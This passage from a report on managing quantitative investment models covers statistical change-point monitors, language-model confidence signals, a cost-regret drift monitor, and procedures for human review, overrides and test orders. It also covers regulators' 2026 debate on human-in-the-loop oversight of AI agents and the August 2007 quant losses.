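The quick signals have a different weakness, which is that they show that something has changed, but not that the model will lose money. Watching each variable separately can also miss a change. *CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two series. At first, each series partly repeats its own previous value. After the change, each follows the other's previous value, in one case with the sign reversed. The variance of each series and their same-day correlation stay the same, although a forecast based on the old pattern would now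 be useless. The paper's method therefore tracks the estimated links between variables over time.

### CUSUM for an accumulating shift

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small pieces of evidence until they justify an alarm. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability density of an observation before the change and *g*(*x*) its density afterwards. The running total *W* starts at zero and changes with each observation:

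*W*(new) = max{0, *W*(old) + ln[*g*(*x*)/*f*(*x*)]}

The alarm goes off when *W* reaches a threshold *h*. For the trading costs in the table, the logarithm simplifies to 0.4 × (*x* − 0.15), where *x* is the cost of an order in percent. An order that costs more than 0.15% raises *W* and a cheaper one lowers it, but never below zero.

*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (Pepelyshev and Polunchenko, 2015) gives formulas for choosing the threshold *h*. The average number of observations before a false alarm is at least *e* to the power *h*. The example fund might accept one false alarm in five years, or 104,000 orders. A threshold of 11.6 guarantees this, but a closer approximation shows that 7.4 is enough. The alarm then comes, on average, about 330 orders, or four trading days, after costs double.

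The delay grows quickly if the change is smaller than the one the fund prepared for. If average costs rise only to 0.15%, the alarm takes nearly four weeks. At 0.13% it takes about three months, because most of the evidence still favours the old average.

The same method can monitor the fund's returns for a fall in the Sharpe ratio from 1.0 to zero. If the fund accepts one false alarm every ten years, detection takes 2.4 years on average. That is still slow, but it is faster than the fixed test because the fund can stop as soon as the evidence is strong. A drawdown limit is a CUSUM designed to detect a fall from 1.0 to −1.0, so it is slow to detect a model whose ratio has only fallen to zero.

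CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same false-alarm rate, but only if observations are independent and the fund knows both *f* and *g*. *Uncovering Market Disorder and Liquidity Trends Detection* (2023) proves a similar result for its model of market liquidity. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko prefer the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which combines the evidence for every possible starting date instead of using only the most likely one. It has the shortest average delay when the change comes after a long quiet period, but on real financial data it seemed only slightly better than CUSUM. It also reacts more slowly if the fund has prepared for the wrong change.

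### Hidden states and regime probabilities

A hidden Markov model, which can label regimes in past data, can also estimate the probability of each regime as new data arrive. The economist James Hamilton proposed a model of this kind in 1989. With a calm state and a stressed one, the fund updates the probability of stress, *p*, each day in two steps:

1. Allow for a switch overnight: *q* = (1 − *b*) × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*), where *a* is the daily chance of moving from calm to stress and *b* the chance of moving back.
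2. Compare the day's return *x* with what each state predicts: *p*(new) = *q* × *g*(*x*) / [*q* × *g*(*x*) + (1 − *q*) × *f*(*x*)], where *f* now describes calm days and *g* stressed ones.

In the example fund's ten years of data, calm stretches lasted 32 months on average and stressed ones 12, so *a* is about 0.15% and *b* about 0.4%. Suppose daily volatility is 0.63% in calm markets and twice that in stressed ones, and that *p* is 1%. If the fund gains or loses 2% in a day, *p* rises to 20%. A second such day raises it to 85%, and a day with no movement then lowers it to 73%.

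If volatility doubles, a hidden-state model typically needs about six trading days to detect the change. If the average monthly return falls from 1.2% to −0.65% while volatility stays the same, it usually needs a year or more. These models are therefore good at detecting turbulence but poor at detecting that a strategy has stopped working when volatility hasn't changed.

The user chooses the number of market states and their names. *Conformal bandits* (2025) uses bull, neutral and bear states, while *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) uses bull, bear and crisis. The 2026 paper fits its model to eight measures of stress, including the correlation between stocks and bonds, and uses only information available on each date. In its training period, annual stock volatility was 9.4% in the bull state, 18.1% in the bear state and 44.4% in the crisis state.

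A regime model labels any market as one of its known states, even a market unlike any in its training data. A model fitted before 2022 on volatility alone could therefore have labelled the market as stressed without showing that bonds no longer cushioned losses on stocks. A model may also mistake a slow trend for a new regime. *ASRI* (2026), which builds a risk index for cryptocurrency markets, is open to this error because its model has a fixed average for each state, while one component of the index drifts upwards by about 4.4 points a year.

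Even with a correct probability, the fund still has to decide when to act. Engelund (2026), in *Regime Detection in Latent Factor Models*, treats this as a separate decision that weighs false alarms, delay and choosing the wrong regime. In simulations, his procedure could outperform simpler rules also available to the fund.

By a rough calculation, halving the example fund's positions for a month gives up $1.2 million of expected gains if the market is calm and avoids $650,000 of expected losses if it is stressed. Before trading costs, this is worthwhile when the probability of stress exceeds 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.65), or about 65%. An investigation costs far less, so the fund can start one at a much lower probability.

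### Bayesian online change-point detection

A hidden-state model needs examples of each regime. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead estimate how long the current run of similar data has lasted, without assuming that the next regime resembles an earlier one. For each new observation, the algorithm, which *Online data-driven changepoint detection for high-dimensional dynamical systems* (2023) writes out in full, does the following:

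1. For every possible run length *r*, calculate π, the probability density of the new observation given only the data from that run.
2. Let each run continue: *P*(*r* + 1) = *P*(*r*) × π × (1 − *H*), where *H* is the chance of a change on any one day.
3. Let a new run begin: *P*(0) is the sum of *P*(*r*) × π × *H* over all run lengths.
4. Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

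The example fund's data contain four changes in about 2,520 trading days, so *H* is about 1/630. If *H* is constant, the probability that a run has just begun equals *H* whatever the data. The alarm should therefore use the combined probability of all short runs, such as those under 20 days.

Suppose the fund measures its daily forecast error in standard deviations, and the last three errors average 2 instead of the usual zero. Assume that either there has been no recent change or there was a change three days ago, and that the change currently has a probability of 5%. If the next error is 2.2, the probability of a change rises to 34%, and a second error of 2.2 raises it to 83%.

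This speed depends on errors being independent within a run. Volatile days tend to cluster, and the algorithm can wrongly flag a cluster as a new regime. A high value of *H* makes it detect changes faster but raises more false alarms. *Online Bayesian inference for multiple changepoints and risk assessment* (2021) applies a related method directly to the returns of investment strategies. The method needs few assumptions, but what it can infer about the average return is still limited by the information in the returns.

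### Adaptive conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the size of past errors to put an error band around each forecast. If 90% of past errors were smaller than 3.3 percentage points, the band is the forecast plus or minus 3.3 points. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, but the method does assume that future errors will resemble past ones.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) relaxes this assumption by changing the target miss rate, α, after each result:

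α(new) = α(old) + γ × (0.1 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the result fell outside the band and 0 otherwise, 0.1 is the miss rate the fund wants in the long run, and γ sets how fast the band adapts. If γ is 0.02, one miss lowers α from 0.1 to 0.082, which widens the band. Five misses in a row lower α to 0.01, which widens the band from 3.3 to about 5.2 points if the errors are bell-shaped. Each result inside the band narrows it slightly. The fund can raise an alarm when the band becomes unusually wide.

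If the typical error doubles, the band at first misses 41% of results instead of 10%. With γ at 0.02 and no update to the stored errors, α takes about 21 trading days to fall to 0.01, and the band still misses a fifth of results at that point. In the long run the miss rate approaches 10% whatever the market does, but over a single year the guarantee allows it to differ from 10% by about 18 percentage points. Even an average near 10% can include calm months when the band is too wide and a turbulent month when it is too narrow.

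A good choice of γ depends on how fast the market changes, which nobody knows in advance. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) lets the method adjust γ over time and reports that it adapted well in a test on stock-market volatility.

Volatility suits the method because the size of the errors changes visibly. But the method barely detects the failure that would hurt the example fund most. If a strong profit report starts to precede a return of −0.5% instead of +1%, and the share's monthly volatility is 9%, the band's miss rate rises only from 10% to about 10.5%.

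### Tests on market data

In *Scale or speed?*, Lyu and Lee (2026) compared several ways to forecast whether US stock volatility over the next 21 trading days would fall in its low, middle or high third. Guessing would be right a third of the time. They refitted the models every year and tested them on data from 2005 to 2025.

| Forecast | Average accuracy across the three classes |
|---|---|
| Same class as the past month | 55.8% |
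| Hidden Markov model's probabilities | 56.1% |
| Regression on volatility over the past day, week and month | 56.2% |
| The same regression plus path signatures | 58.9% |

Path signatures, numbers that summarise the order of price movements, did not reliably improve forecasts for developed markets outside the United States. The hidden Markov model was hardly more accurate than assuming no change, although its probabilities were somewhat better than simple historical frequencies.

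Lyu and Lee also found that identifying regimes more accurately did not produce earlier warnings at the same false-alarm rate. A regime that has lasted for months is easy to recognise, but by then the fund has traded through much of it. The more accurate forecasts also did not reliably improve the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that adjusted its size to expected volatility. Even 21 years of daily returns were too few to detect differences of the size Lyu and Lee observed.

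*Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (2025) tests change-point detection on market data from 2023. Its new method took 91.9 hours on average to detect unusual stretches of data. The standard Bayesian method took 87.8 hours but missed several evident ones. Both took about a week to detect the one isolated change that both found. The new method detected a change around the US banking crisis of March 2023, but most of the unusual stretches were public holidays, when markets were closed. A fund should build the holiday calendar into its monitor so that staff don't spend time investigating holidays such as Presidents' Day.

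All of these methods work best on sudden changes, but many strategies fade slowly. *AlphaAgent* (2025) found that the correlations between several established signals and later returns on a Chinese share index fell from between 0.02 and 0.04 to about zero over five years. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) also found a gradual decline in a strategy based on TimesFM, a general forecasting model, with no sudden drop when the developers published either version of the model.

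A monitor that the fund keeps refitting can also miss a slow decline, because each refit treats the latest data as normal. The fund should keep the validation results as a fixed baseline and compare each month's results with it.

### A monitor of costs and decisions

Like the market, the fund's trading software can change, especially after a monthly refit. Aldridge and Krawciw propose a drift monitor that tracks how strongly trading decisions react to costs. The monitor is based on an identity from a companion paper by Aldridge, *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026). Regret here means the loss from basing a decision on the expected cost instead of the actual one.

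Let *ĉ* be the expected cost, *c* the actual cost and Δ the difference, *c* − *ĉ*. Let π(*c*) be the order that the software would choose at cost *c*. The loss on one decision is

−∫₀¹ Δ × [π(*ĉ* + *u*Δ) − π(*ĉ*)] d*u*,

and it can never exceed −Δ × [π(*c*) − π(*ĉ*)]. The integral moves the cost gradually from its expected to its actual value and adds up how much the order would have changed on the way. Averaged over many decisions, with the mean cost *μ* as the expected cost, this becomes

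Regret = −∫₀¹ Cov(*c_u*, π(*c_u*)) / *u* d*u* ≤ −Cov(*c*, π(*c*)),

where *c_u* = *μ* + *u*(*c* − *μ*) and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities move together. If orders did not react to costs at all, regret would be zero, because knowing the cost would change nothing.

Suppose the example fund expects to pay 0.1% and orders $1 million of a share, but would have ordered only $600,000 had it known the actual cost was 0.3%. The upper bound on the regret is 0.2% of the $400,000 difference, or $800. If the order shrinks linearly as costs rise, the regret is half of that, $400, because the first excess dollars lose almost nothing and only the last ones lose the full 0.2%.

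A passive monitor calculates the covariance from past costs and orders, so it works even for a supplier's secret model. A replay monitor reruns the decision software with different costs and all other inputs unchanged, which gives the exact regret but requires access to the software. Either monitor raises an alarm when its recent average is too far above the level measured during validation.

Aldridge and Krawciw tested the replay and passive monitors on 500 artificial periods. From period 300, the simulated policy reacted to costs six times as strongly as before, while staying within its position limit. They averaged each monitor's readings over 20 periods and set the alarm four standard deviations above the validated mean. The replay monitor raised the alarm 7 periods after the change and the passive monitor 55 periods after it. Neither raised a false alarm in the 100 periods set aside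 to check for them.

They then repeated the test 810 times with different settings and random numbers. The replay monitor detected every change and the passive one detected 99.9% of them. With the original settings, the average delay was 5.5 periods for the replay monitor and 16.3 for the passive one, so the 55-period delay in the main example was unusually long. The replay monitor's false-alarm rate was about 1% per period. Setting the alarm at five standard deviations reduced that to 0.3% but raised the average delay to 8.3 periods.

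The test used only artificial data and one abrupt change. The identity also applies only to software that optimises a fixed objective in which cost enters linearly, which many AI agents don't do. The validated baseline may also be flawed.

The monitor can also register a change in the market as a change in the software. In the test, regret before the change was half the policy's reactivity multiplied by the variance of costs, or 0.10. If the volatility of costs doubled and the policy stayed the same, regret would rise to about 0.40, well above the alarm level of 0.25. The fund could reduce this problem by dividing regret by the variance of costs. The monitor could also miss a regime change in which strong profits began to precede falling prices, because the software might react to costs exactly as before.

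### Confidence signals from language models

The confidence a language model states in its forecast is a poor warning signal. The probabilities it assigns to each possible next word before it answers may be a better one. If the model can answer only "positive" or "negative", a split of 95% to 5% indicates high confidence and a split of 52% to 48% indicates low confidence.

In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) asked GPT-4o to classify 100,000 news items about companies and compared its answers with each share's return from open to close that day. The model was right about 64.7% of the time in the fifth of cases where its internal confidence was highest, and 51% in the fifth where it was lowest. In a separate trading simulation, using only high-confidence forecasts raised the Sharpe ratio from 4.24 to 5.15. Low-confidence forecasts did not earn reliable returns.

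The model's stated confidence did not improve the strategy, even though it tended to rank forecasts in a similar order. This is partly because the model gives its confidence after choosing an answer. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same question about the same news item, its stated confidence was 0.034 higher on average if it answered "positive".

Inner confidence was lower on days with unusually heavy news and for items that came with unusually heavy trading. A falling average might therefore be a sign of a confused market. But inner confidence can also be high because the outcome was in the model's training data, so the fund should set its baseline using news from after the training cutoff.

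Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, had much less success with smaller, openly available models. They tested five ways of measuring confidence on two models, using news about large US companies, many of them in technology. None of the 18 combinations reliably selected better trades. One measure based on word probabilities averaged 97% to 98% confidence when the models were right only about half the time. Statistical correction fixed the confidence levels but not the ranking of forecasts by confidence, so it could not help the fund choose the best ones.

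The two studies tested different models on different shares. Chen and colleagues found the largest gains in small, rarely traded companies, which Singh and Rezaeimanesh did not cover. The link between stated confidence and accuracy was weaker in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022 and 2023, so a fund can't rely on a calibration from a few years earlier.

Using a model's confidence to set the size of a trade is more dangerous than using it to rank trades. Singh and Rezaeimanesh used 2021 data to set each system's scale for a volatility of 5%, but one model's system had a volatility of 11.7% to 13.8% in 2022 and 2023. Replacing a language model can cause the same problem, because the new model may report 90% confidence where the old one reported 70%.

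In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined models' internal calculations and found that a model's stated confidence contains information about the quality of its answer beyond the word probabilities. Their experiments did not involve markets, so they don't show that stated confidence can predict returns.

Aldridge and Krawciw recommend basing kill switches on inner confidence. Given the mixed results, a fund should first use inner confidence to send forecasts to a person. The fund can also measure accuracy directly. If the accuracy of high-confidence forecasts fell from 64.7% to 51%, about 78 independent forecasts would be enough to detect the change.

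### False alarms and who must answer them

Suppose the fund checks 20 indicators each week, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The fund should expect 10.4 false alarms a year (20 × 52 × 0.01). If the indicators are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given week is 18%. Checking them every trading day at the same error rate would produce about 50 a year.

Real changes are much rarer. If the fund goes through two new stressed regimes in ten years and each sets off five indicators, it gets one true alarm a year on average. Only about one alarm in eleven would then be real. Staff who see mostly false alarms learn to ignore all alarms, as may have happened with the warnings at Citigroup and Knight.

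The fund could cut false alarms to one a year by lowering each indicator's error rate to about 0.1%. Each test would then need about 55% more data to keep the same power. Thresholds can also be far too loose. *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books* (2026) starts with a threshold that 15% of the previous day's readings exceeded. That may suit a program that reads an order book every second, but it would give the example fund three alarms a week from its 20 indicators.

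Counting how many indicators go off together works better. With 20 independent indicators, exactly one goes off in about nine weeks a year and exactly two in about one week a year. Three or more go off together about once in 19 years. Real indicators are related, so joint false alarms will be more common. If five of the 20 measure volatility in slightly different ways, the fund should count them as one.

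The deadlines should reflect how much the fund could lose while waiting. In the worst tested regime, it loses about $95,000 per trading day on average, or about $480,000 over a five-day investigation. That is acceptable for a single alarm that is probably false, but not for three alarms at once.

The fund should replace each role in the table below with a person's name and telephone number. That person must decide by the deadline whether to override or pause the model, and record the reason. If nobody answers in time, the alarm moves up a level.

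| Level | Trigger | Expected false alarms | Person responsible (deputy) | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | One indicator in a week | Nine a year | Head of research (senior analyst) | Five trading days |
| Warning | Two indicators in the same week | One a year | Risk officer (compliance officer) | End of the next trading day |
| Serious | Three or more indicators in the same week, or a 65% probability of stress | One in 19 years for the indicators, if independent | Chief investment officer (risk officer) | Before the market next opens |
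| Emergency | Daily loss limit reached, or a large position nobody can explain | Depends on the limit | Whichever of the three kill-switch holders is on duty (the other two) | Five minutes |

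## Reviewing, overriding or pausing the model

When an alarm goes off or a large order reaches the manager's queue, someone at the example fund has to decide whether to let the model continue. That person can go wrong by approving everything the model proposes, or by abandoning a sound model after seeing it make mistakes.

### How review becomes a formality

The manager reviews 40 orders a week, and on average 1.4 of them contain a mistake she could recognise. Approving an order unread is therefore the right decision more than 96% of the time. It also saves her two minutes and rarely has consequences that anyone notices, so even a conscientious reviewer can develop automation bias.

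Rare mistakes are also harder to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

A better model can lead its reviewers to make worse judgments. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV and judged applicants less accurately than those with the poorer one.

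AI agents add to the workload. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users have to pursue their own goals while judging the accuracy and safety of steps that an agent produces faster than they can read. Many users develop "approval fatigue" and approve one request after another without paying attention. The trader at Citigroup who dismissed hundreds of warnings together did something similar with much older software.

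Explaining an AI's answer does not necessarily help people judge it. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on people who used AI to judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In research reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues, people also mistook fluent writing and citations for signs of accuracy.

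Suppose a language model adds a note to the order for the retailer's shares, "Profits beat expectations by 10% and management sounded confident." The note may be true, but it doesn't help the manager find a mistake. She would learn more from the date of the last price, the retailer's share count in the database and the two inputs that contributed most to the forecast, because she can check each against another source.

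Much of the recent evidence on supervising agents comes from programming. Mitchell and colleagues describe work by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers, who tended to trust an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An investment manager might similarly assume that an order is sound because it is within the fund's limits.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of how people adapt. New users of its coding agent let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving every step to watching for problems. The figures come from the company that sells the agent, and they do not show whether the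 interruptions caught mistakes.

Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to AI agents. Their position paper draws part of its evidence from developers' own accounts, so it makes skill loss plausible but doesn't show how quickly it would affect a portfolio manager.

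### Abandoning a sound model after visible errors

An investment model makes many visible errors even when it works as intended. If its forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with returns, it gets the direction right only about 51.6% of the time. A manager who reviews 40 orders a week will then see an average of about 19 go the wrong way.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied how people react to such errors. In five experiments, participants could choose whether their cash bonus depended on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. The tasks were to predict business students' success from their applications or to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student tasks and nearly twice as large in the airline tasks.

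Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

A little control reduced this aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers asked people to predict pupils' test scores. Just under half chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about two-thirds when they could move each forecast by up to two percentile points.

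The example fund could similarly let its manager adjust any position by up to a tenth, or $300,000 for the $3 million holding in the retailer. If her adjustments were random, with a standard deviation of 10% of each position, they would lower the fund's Sharpe ratio by only about 0.5%. That would cost about $100,000 a year in expected gains, plus extra trading costs. The loss may be worth accepting if it stops her from abandoning the model altogether.

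In other experiments, reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a person. But this preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among experienced forecasters. Both conditions apply to a portfolio manager, though none of these experiments involved managing real money.

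The same person can have both faults. A manager might approve orders unread for a year and then demand that the fund drop the model after three losing months in a row. A model with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 has about a 34% chance of such a run within a year, and a worthless one has about a 58% chance. Dropping models on this basis would often reject a good one and still let many worthless ones survive the year.

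### The dispute over whether a human in the loop can scale

In British discussions in 2026, people repeatedly objected that AI agents act too often for humans to approve everything. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, put this more strongly than the Bank of England's own summary of its roundtables with banks and insurers, which records only that agentic AI "challenged" the human-in-the-loop concept.

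At the AI Consortium's February meeting, members said that human-in-the-loop oversight might become "increasingly strained" as firms moved agents from the back office to market-facing work. One member expected errors to become harder to detect as they grew in number and variety, and suggested that firms might have to monitor a system's components in real time instead of its outputs. Others feared that agents would act too fast for the usual escalation procedures. They also warned that a kill switch could cause harm, for example by stopping payments across the financial system.

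Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, accepted part of the objection in June. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said it was probably unrealistic to keep a human in the loop for everything agents do. She added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, so in trading the objection applies more to what firms may do next than to what they do now.

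The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, made a similar point in draft guidance that month. It noted that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them, so real-time human monitoring becomes impractical as use grows. It suggested that effective monitoring may require another AI system. It also listed misconceptions that weaken oversight, including the belief that human involvement ensures oversight is effective.

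Approving every step would take the manager far longer than reviewing finished orders. If an agent took 200 steps to prepare each of the example fund's 40 selected orders, and she spent ten seconds on each step, she would need about 22 hours a week. Reviewing only the finished orders takes 80 minutes. The fund can therefore have a person approve large orders and use software to monitor the steps behind them.

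Officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board said in May that accountability matters more than individual approvals, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). Holding executives accountable gives them a reason to invest in good controls, but it doesn't stop a bad order. The founder of Situational Awareness accepted full responsibility for investors' losses, but only after they had lost the money.

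At the AI Consortium's June meeting, members said that firms rely widely on a human in the loop but that this "may not be practical in all contexts". One of the consortium's workshops proposed that a firm identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it and apply controls chosen in advance.

In its final guidance, published on 15 October, the Financial Stability Board supports human approval for a narrower set of actions. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the Board says that more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like humans.

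These positions are closer than the headlines suggest, since all of them allow some actions without human approval and none argues for ending it for the most consequential ones. The meeting records contain opinions rather than measurements, and many participants work for firms that would have to pay for more reviewers. The records don't show whether a person who approves an important action will notice when it is wrong, so a firm has to test that on its own staff.

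### A procedure for reviewing orders

The example fund could use this procedure for its 40 selected orders:

1. The software shows the manager the company's recent news and accounts but hides the model's order. She records whether she expects the share to do better or worse than the market over the next month.
2. The software reveals the order and the inputs behind it.
3. If she wants to intervene, she states the fact that the model lacks, with its source and date, or identifies the error in the data.
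4. She chooses an action from a fixed menu.
5. She sets an expiry date, after which the software removes the override unless she gives a new reason to extend it.

Recording her view first reduces anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer seen before forming one's own. It also gives her regular practice at forecasting. The software can include a few shares that the model does not recommend trading, so that a share's presence in the queue does not reveal the model's recommendation.

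For step 3, she has to check that neither the model nor the share price already reflects the fact. If the lawsuit against the retailer became public after Monday's close, the model used a price that did not reflect it. If it became public three weeks ago, investors have probably already priced it in, and cancelling the order would count the bad news twice.

A manager who has only a bad feeling about an order should let it through and record the feeling. The fund can later check whether her feelings predict returns, without having blocked any orders on the strength of them. She should be able to use the kill switch without first explaining why, because a software fault could continue during the delay.

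The menu might look like this:

| Action | When it fits | Who decides | Maximum duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel an order | A missing fact or data error affects one company | Portfolio manager | Five trading days |
| Shrink an order | The forecast is doubtful but probably still useful | Portfolio manager | Five trading days |
| Pause new positions | Several alarms go off and nobody yet knows why | Chief investment officer | Ten trading days |
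| Switch to a simpler model | The relations behind the main model appear to have failed | Chief investment officer and risk officer together | One month |

Cancelling the purchase does not change the forecast, so the optimiser will probably propose it again the next day. The software therefore has to store the cancellation as a temporary ban on buying the retailer's shares. Without expiry dates, such bans would accumulate until the fund was no longer following its model.

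Pausing new positions gives the fund more time, but the portfolio shrinks as the fund keeps selling as normal. Switching to a simpler model keeps the fund invested, provided that someone has validated that model beforehand. The simpler model might rank companies on two or three long-established measures, such as profits relative to share price, and hold equal amounts of the top-ranked ones.

Suppose the simpler model earns 0.5% a month in calm markets and nothing in stressed ones, while the main model gains 1.2% in calm markets and loses 0.65% in stressed ones. Switching to the simpler model gives up 0.7 percentage points in a calm month and saves 0.65 in a stressed one. If moving the portfolio across and back costs 0.2% of its value, a one-month switch is worthwhile when the probability of stress exceeds (0.7 + 0.2) / 1.35, or about 67%. If the same conditions last three months, the threshold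 falls to about 57% because the cost is still incurred only once.

The menu deliberately has no option to buy more than the model proposes, because managers could otherwise use overrides to bet on shares they favour. A manager who thinks the model is too cautious about a share can use her small adjustment allowance, but a larger purchase would need the risk officer's approval.

### Test cases for the reviewer

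A manager who approves every order may not be paying attention, or the orders may all be sound. The fund can find out which by adding orders with deliberate mistakes to her queue. Airport security software similarly tests screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

To test whether the manager catches errors, the fund could add two faulty orders a week to those she reviews. One might rest on a misrecorded share split, and the other on an analyst's note that cites a nonexistent document. The fund could also add one sound order that looks odd, to test whether she cancels anything unusual. She should know that tests occur, but not which orders are tests. Each test order needs a hidden flag that makes the software block it if she approves it. Reviewing the three extra orders would take her six minutes a week.

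After a year she has seen about 100 faulty test orders. If she caught 70, her true detection rate is probably between 61% and 79%. The fund should compare her detection rate near the start of the queue with her rate near the end, since a drop would indicate fatigue. Frequent test orders may also improve her attention by making errors less rare.

Whether her review is worthwhile depends on the losses it prevents and the gains it gives up, as well as her detection rate. Suppose she catches 70% of faulty orders and wrongly cancels 5% of sound ones. In an average week, she stops about one faulty order and two sound ones. If the model's claimed annual gain of $20 million is spread evenly over everything it trades, each cancelled sound order of $500,000 gives up about $4,800. The review breaks even if the faulty orders she stops would have lost an average of about $9,500 each, or 1.9% of their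 value. The average would reach about that level if one in sixteen of those orders would have lost 30% and the rest nothing.

Test cases can contain only the mistakes their designer thought of, and reviewers may learn to spot tests instead of real problems. The fund should therefore base the cases on real incidents, including its own near misses, and replace them regularly.

### Scoring overrides

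Suppose the manager reviews 400 orders over ten weeks and cancels 40 purchases. If the money stayed in cash instead, the cancellations helped only if the 40 purchases would together have returned less than cash after costs.

The fund can calculate how trades it did not make would have performed. It records the price at which it would have bought each share, follows the share for 21 trading days and subtracts the cost of buying and selling. It should weight the results by the size of each order. Counting how many decisions were right would be misleading, because avoiding 25 small losses does not make up for missing one very large gain.

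Consider these invented results, measured above cash:

| Orders | Average return after costs |
|---|---|
| 360 approved | 1.0% |
| 40 cancelled | 0.3% |

The orders the manager cancelled did worse than the ones she approved, which may be a sign of skill. She still cost the fund money, because the 40 cancelled purchases of $500,000 each would have gained $60,000 in total. If the optimiser had put that money into other shares that earned 0.8%, her cancellations would have left the fund $100,000 better off. The log therefore has to record how the money from cancelled orders was used.

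The same method works for other overrides. A cancelled sale helped if the share's later return, plus the trading costs saved, beat the return on cash. If she halves an order, she gets credit or blame for the half that wasn't traded. During a pause or a switch to the simpler model, the fund keeps running the main model without trading on it, then compares the results it would have produced with the fund's actual results.

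Forty cancellations are far too few for a verdict. Suppose a typical share's monthly volatility is 9%. If the orders are independent, an average over 40 of them has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, several times the 0.3% in the example. The table applies the same test as for live monitoring, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit:

| Average loss avoided per cancellation | Cancellations needed | Time at four a week |
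|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | Five weeks |
| 2% | 125 | Seven months |
| 1% | 501 | 2.4 years |
| 0.5% | 2,004 | 9.6 years |

Related cancellations count for less, since the manager has made close to one decision if she rejects ten retailers because she expects weak consumer spending. Rare disasters make the score even less reliable, because her value may depend on avoiding a single collapse that has not happened yet.

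In the meantime the fund can use evidence that accumulates faster, such as whether the facts she stated were true, whether the model lacked them and how she performed on the test cases. It can also score her overrides separately by type of reason. Overrides for data errors might prove useful within months, while those based on her view of the economy remain unproven.

Decisions about the whole portfolio are so rare that the fund may never have enough of them to evaluate statistically. It has to judge them instead by whether the person followed the agreed procedure and used the information available at the time.

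### August 2007: cutting or holding

From 6 to 9 August 2007, some of the most successful stock hedge funds in history reported record losses. Khandani and Lo write that the losses seemed concentrated among quantitative funds that balanced share purchases with short sales, which profit if the share price falls.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed the week using a simple strategy that bought shares that had done worse than the market the day before and sold short those that had done better. The strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, so funds using similar strategies had a growing incentive to borrow.

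| Day | Return with $1 bought and $1 sold short per dollar of capital | Return with $4 bought and $4 sold short |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | 5.92% | 23.67% |

With the higher leverage, a fund that sold everything on Thursday evening lost about 25% in three days, while one that kept to its strategy through Friday lost about 7%.

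Khandani and Lo suggest that the losses began with the rapid sale of one or more large quantitative portfolios, probably because of a margin call or a decision to reduce risk. Other funds that held similar shares lost money and sold too. Prices recovered when the selling stopped. The explanation fits the pattern, but Khandani and Lo inferred it from simulations and hedge-fund returns, without records of who sold what.

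On Thursday evening a manager could not know that the rebound would come the next day. Suppose she thought Friday would bring either another loss of 11.43% or a gain of 23.67%. Holding the position had a positive expected return if the chance of a gain was above about 33%. But a second such loss would have left the fund with higher leverage down 34% since Monday. If its lenders would have closed it at a 30% loss, holding the full position risked the fund's closure on Friday.

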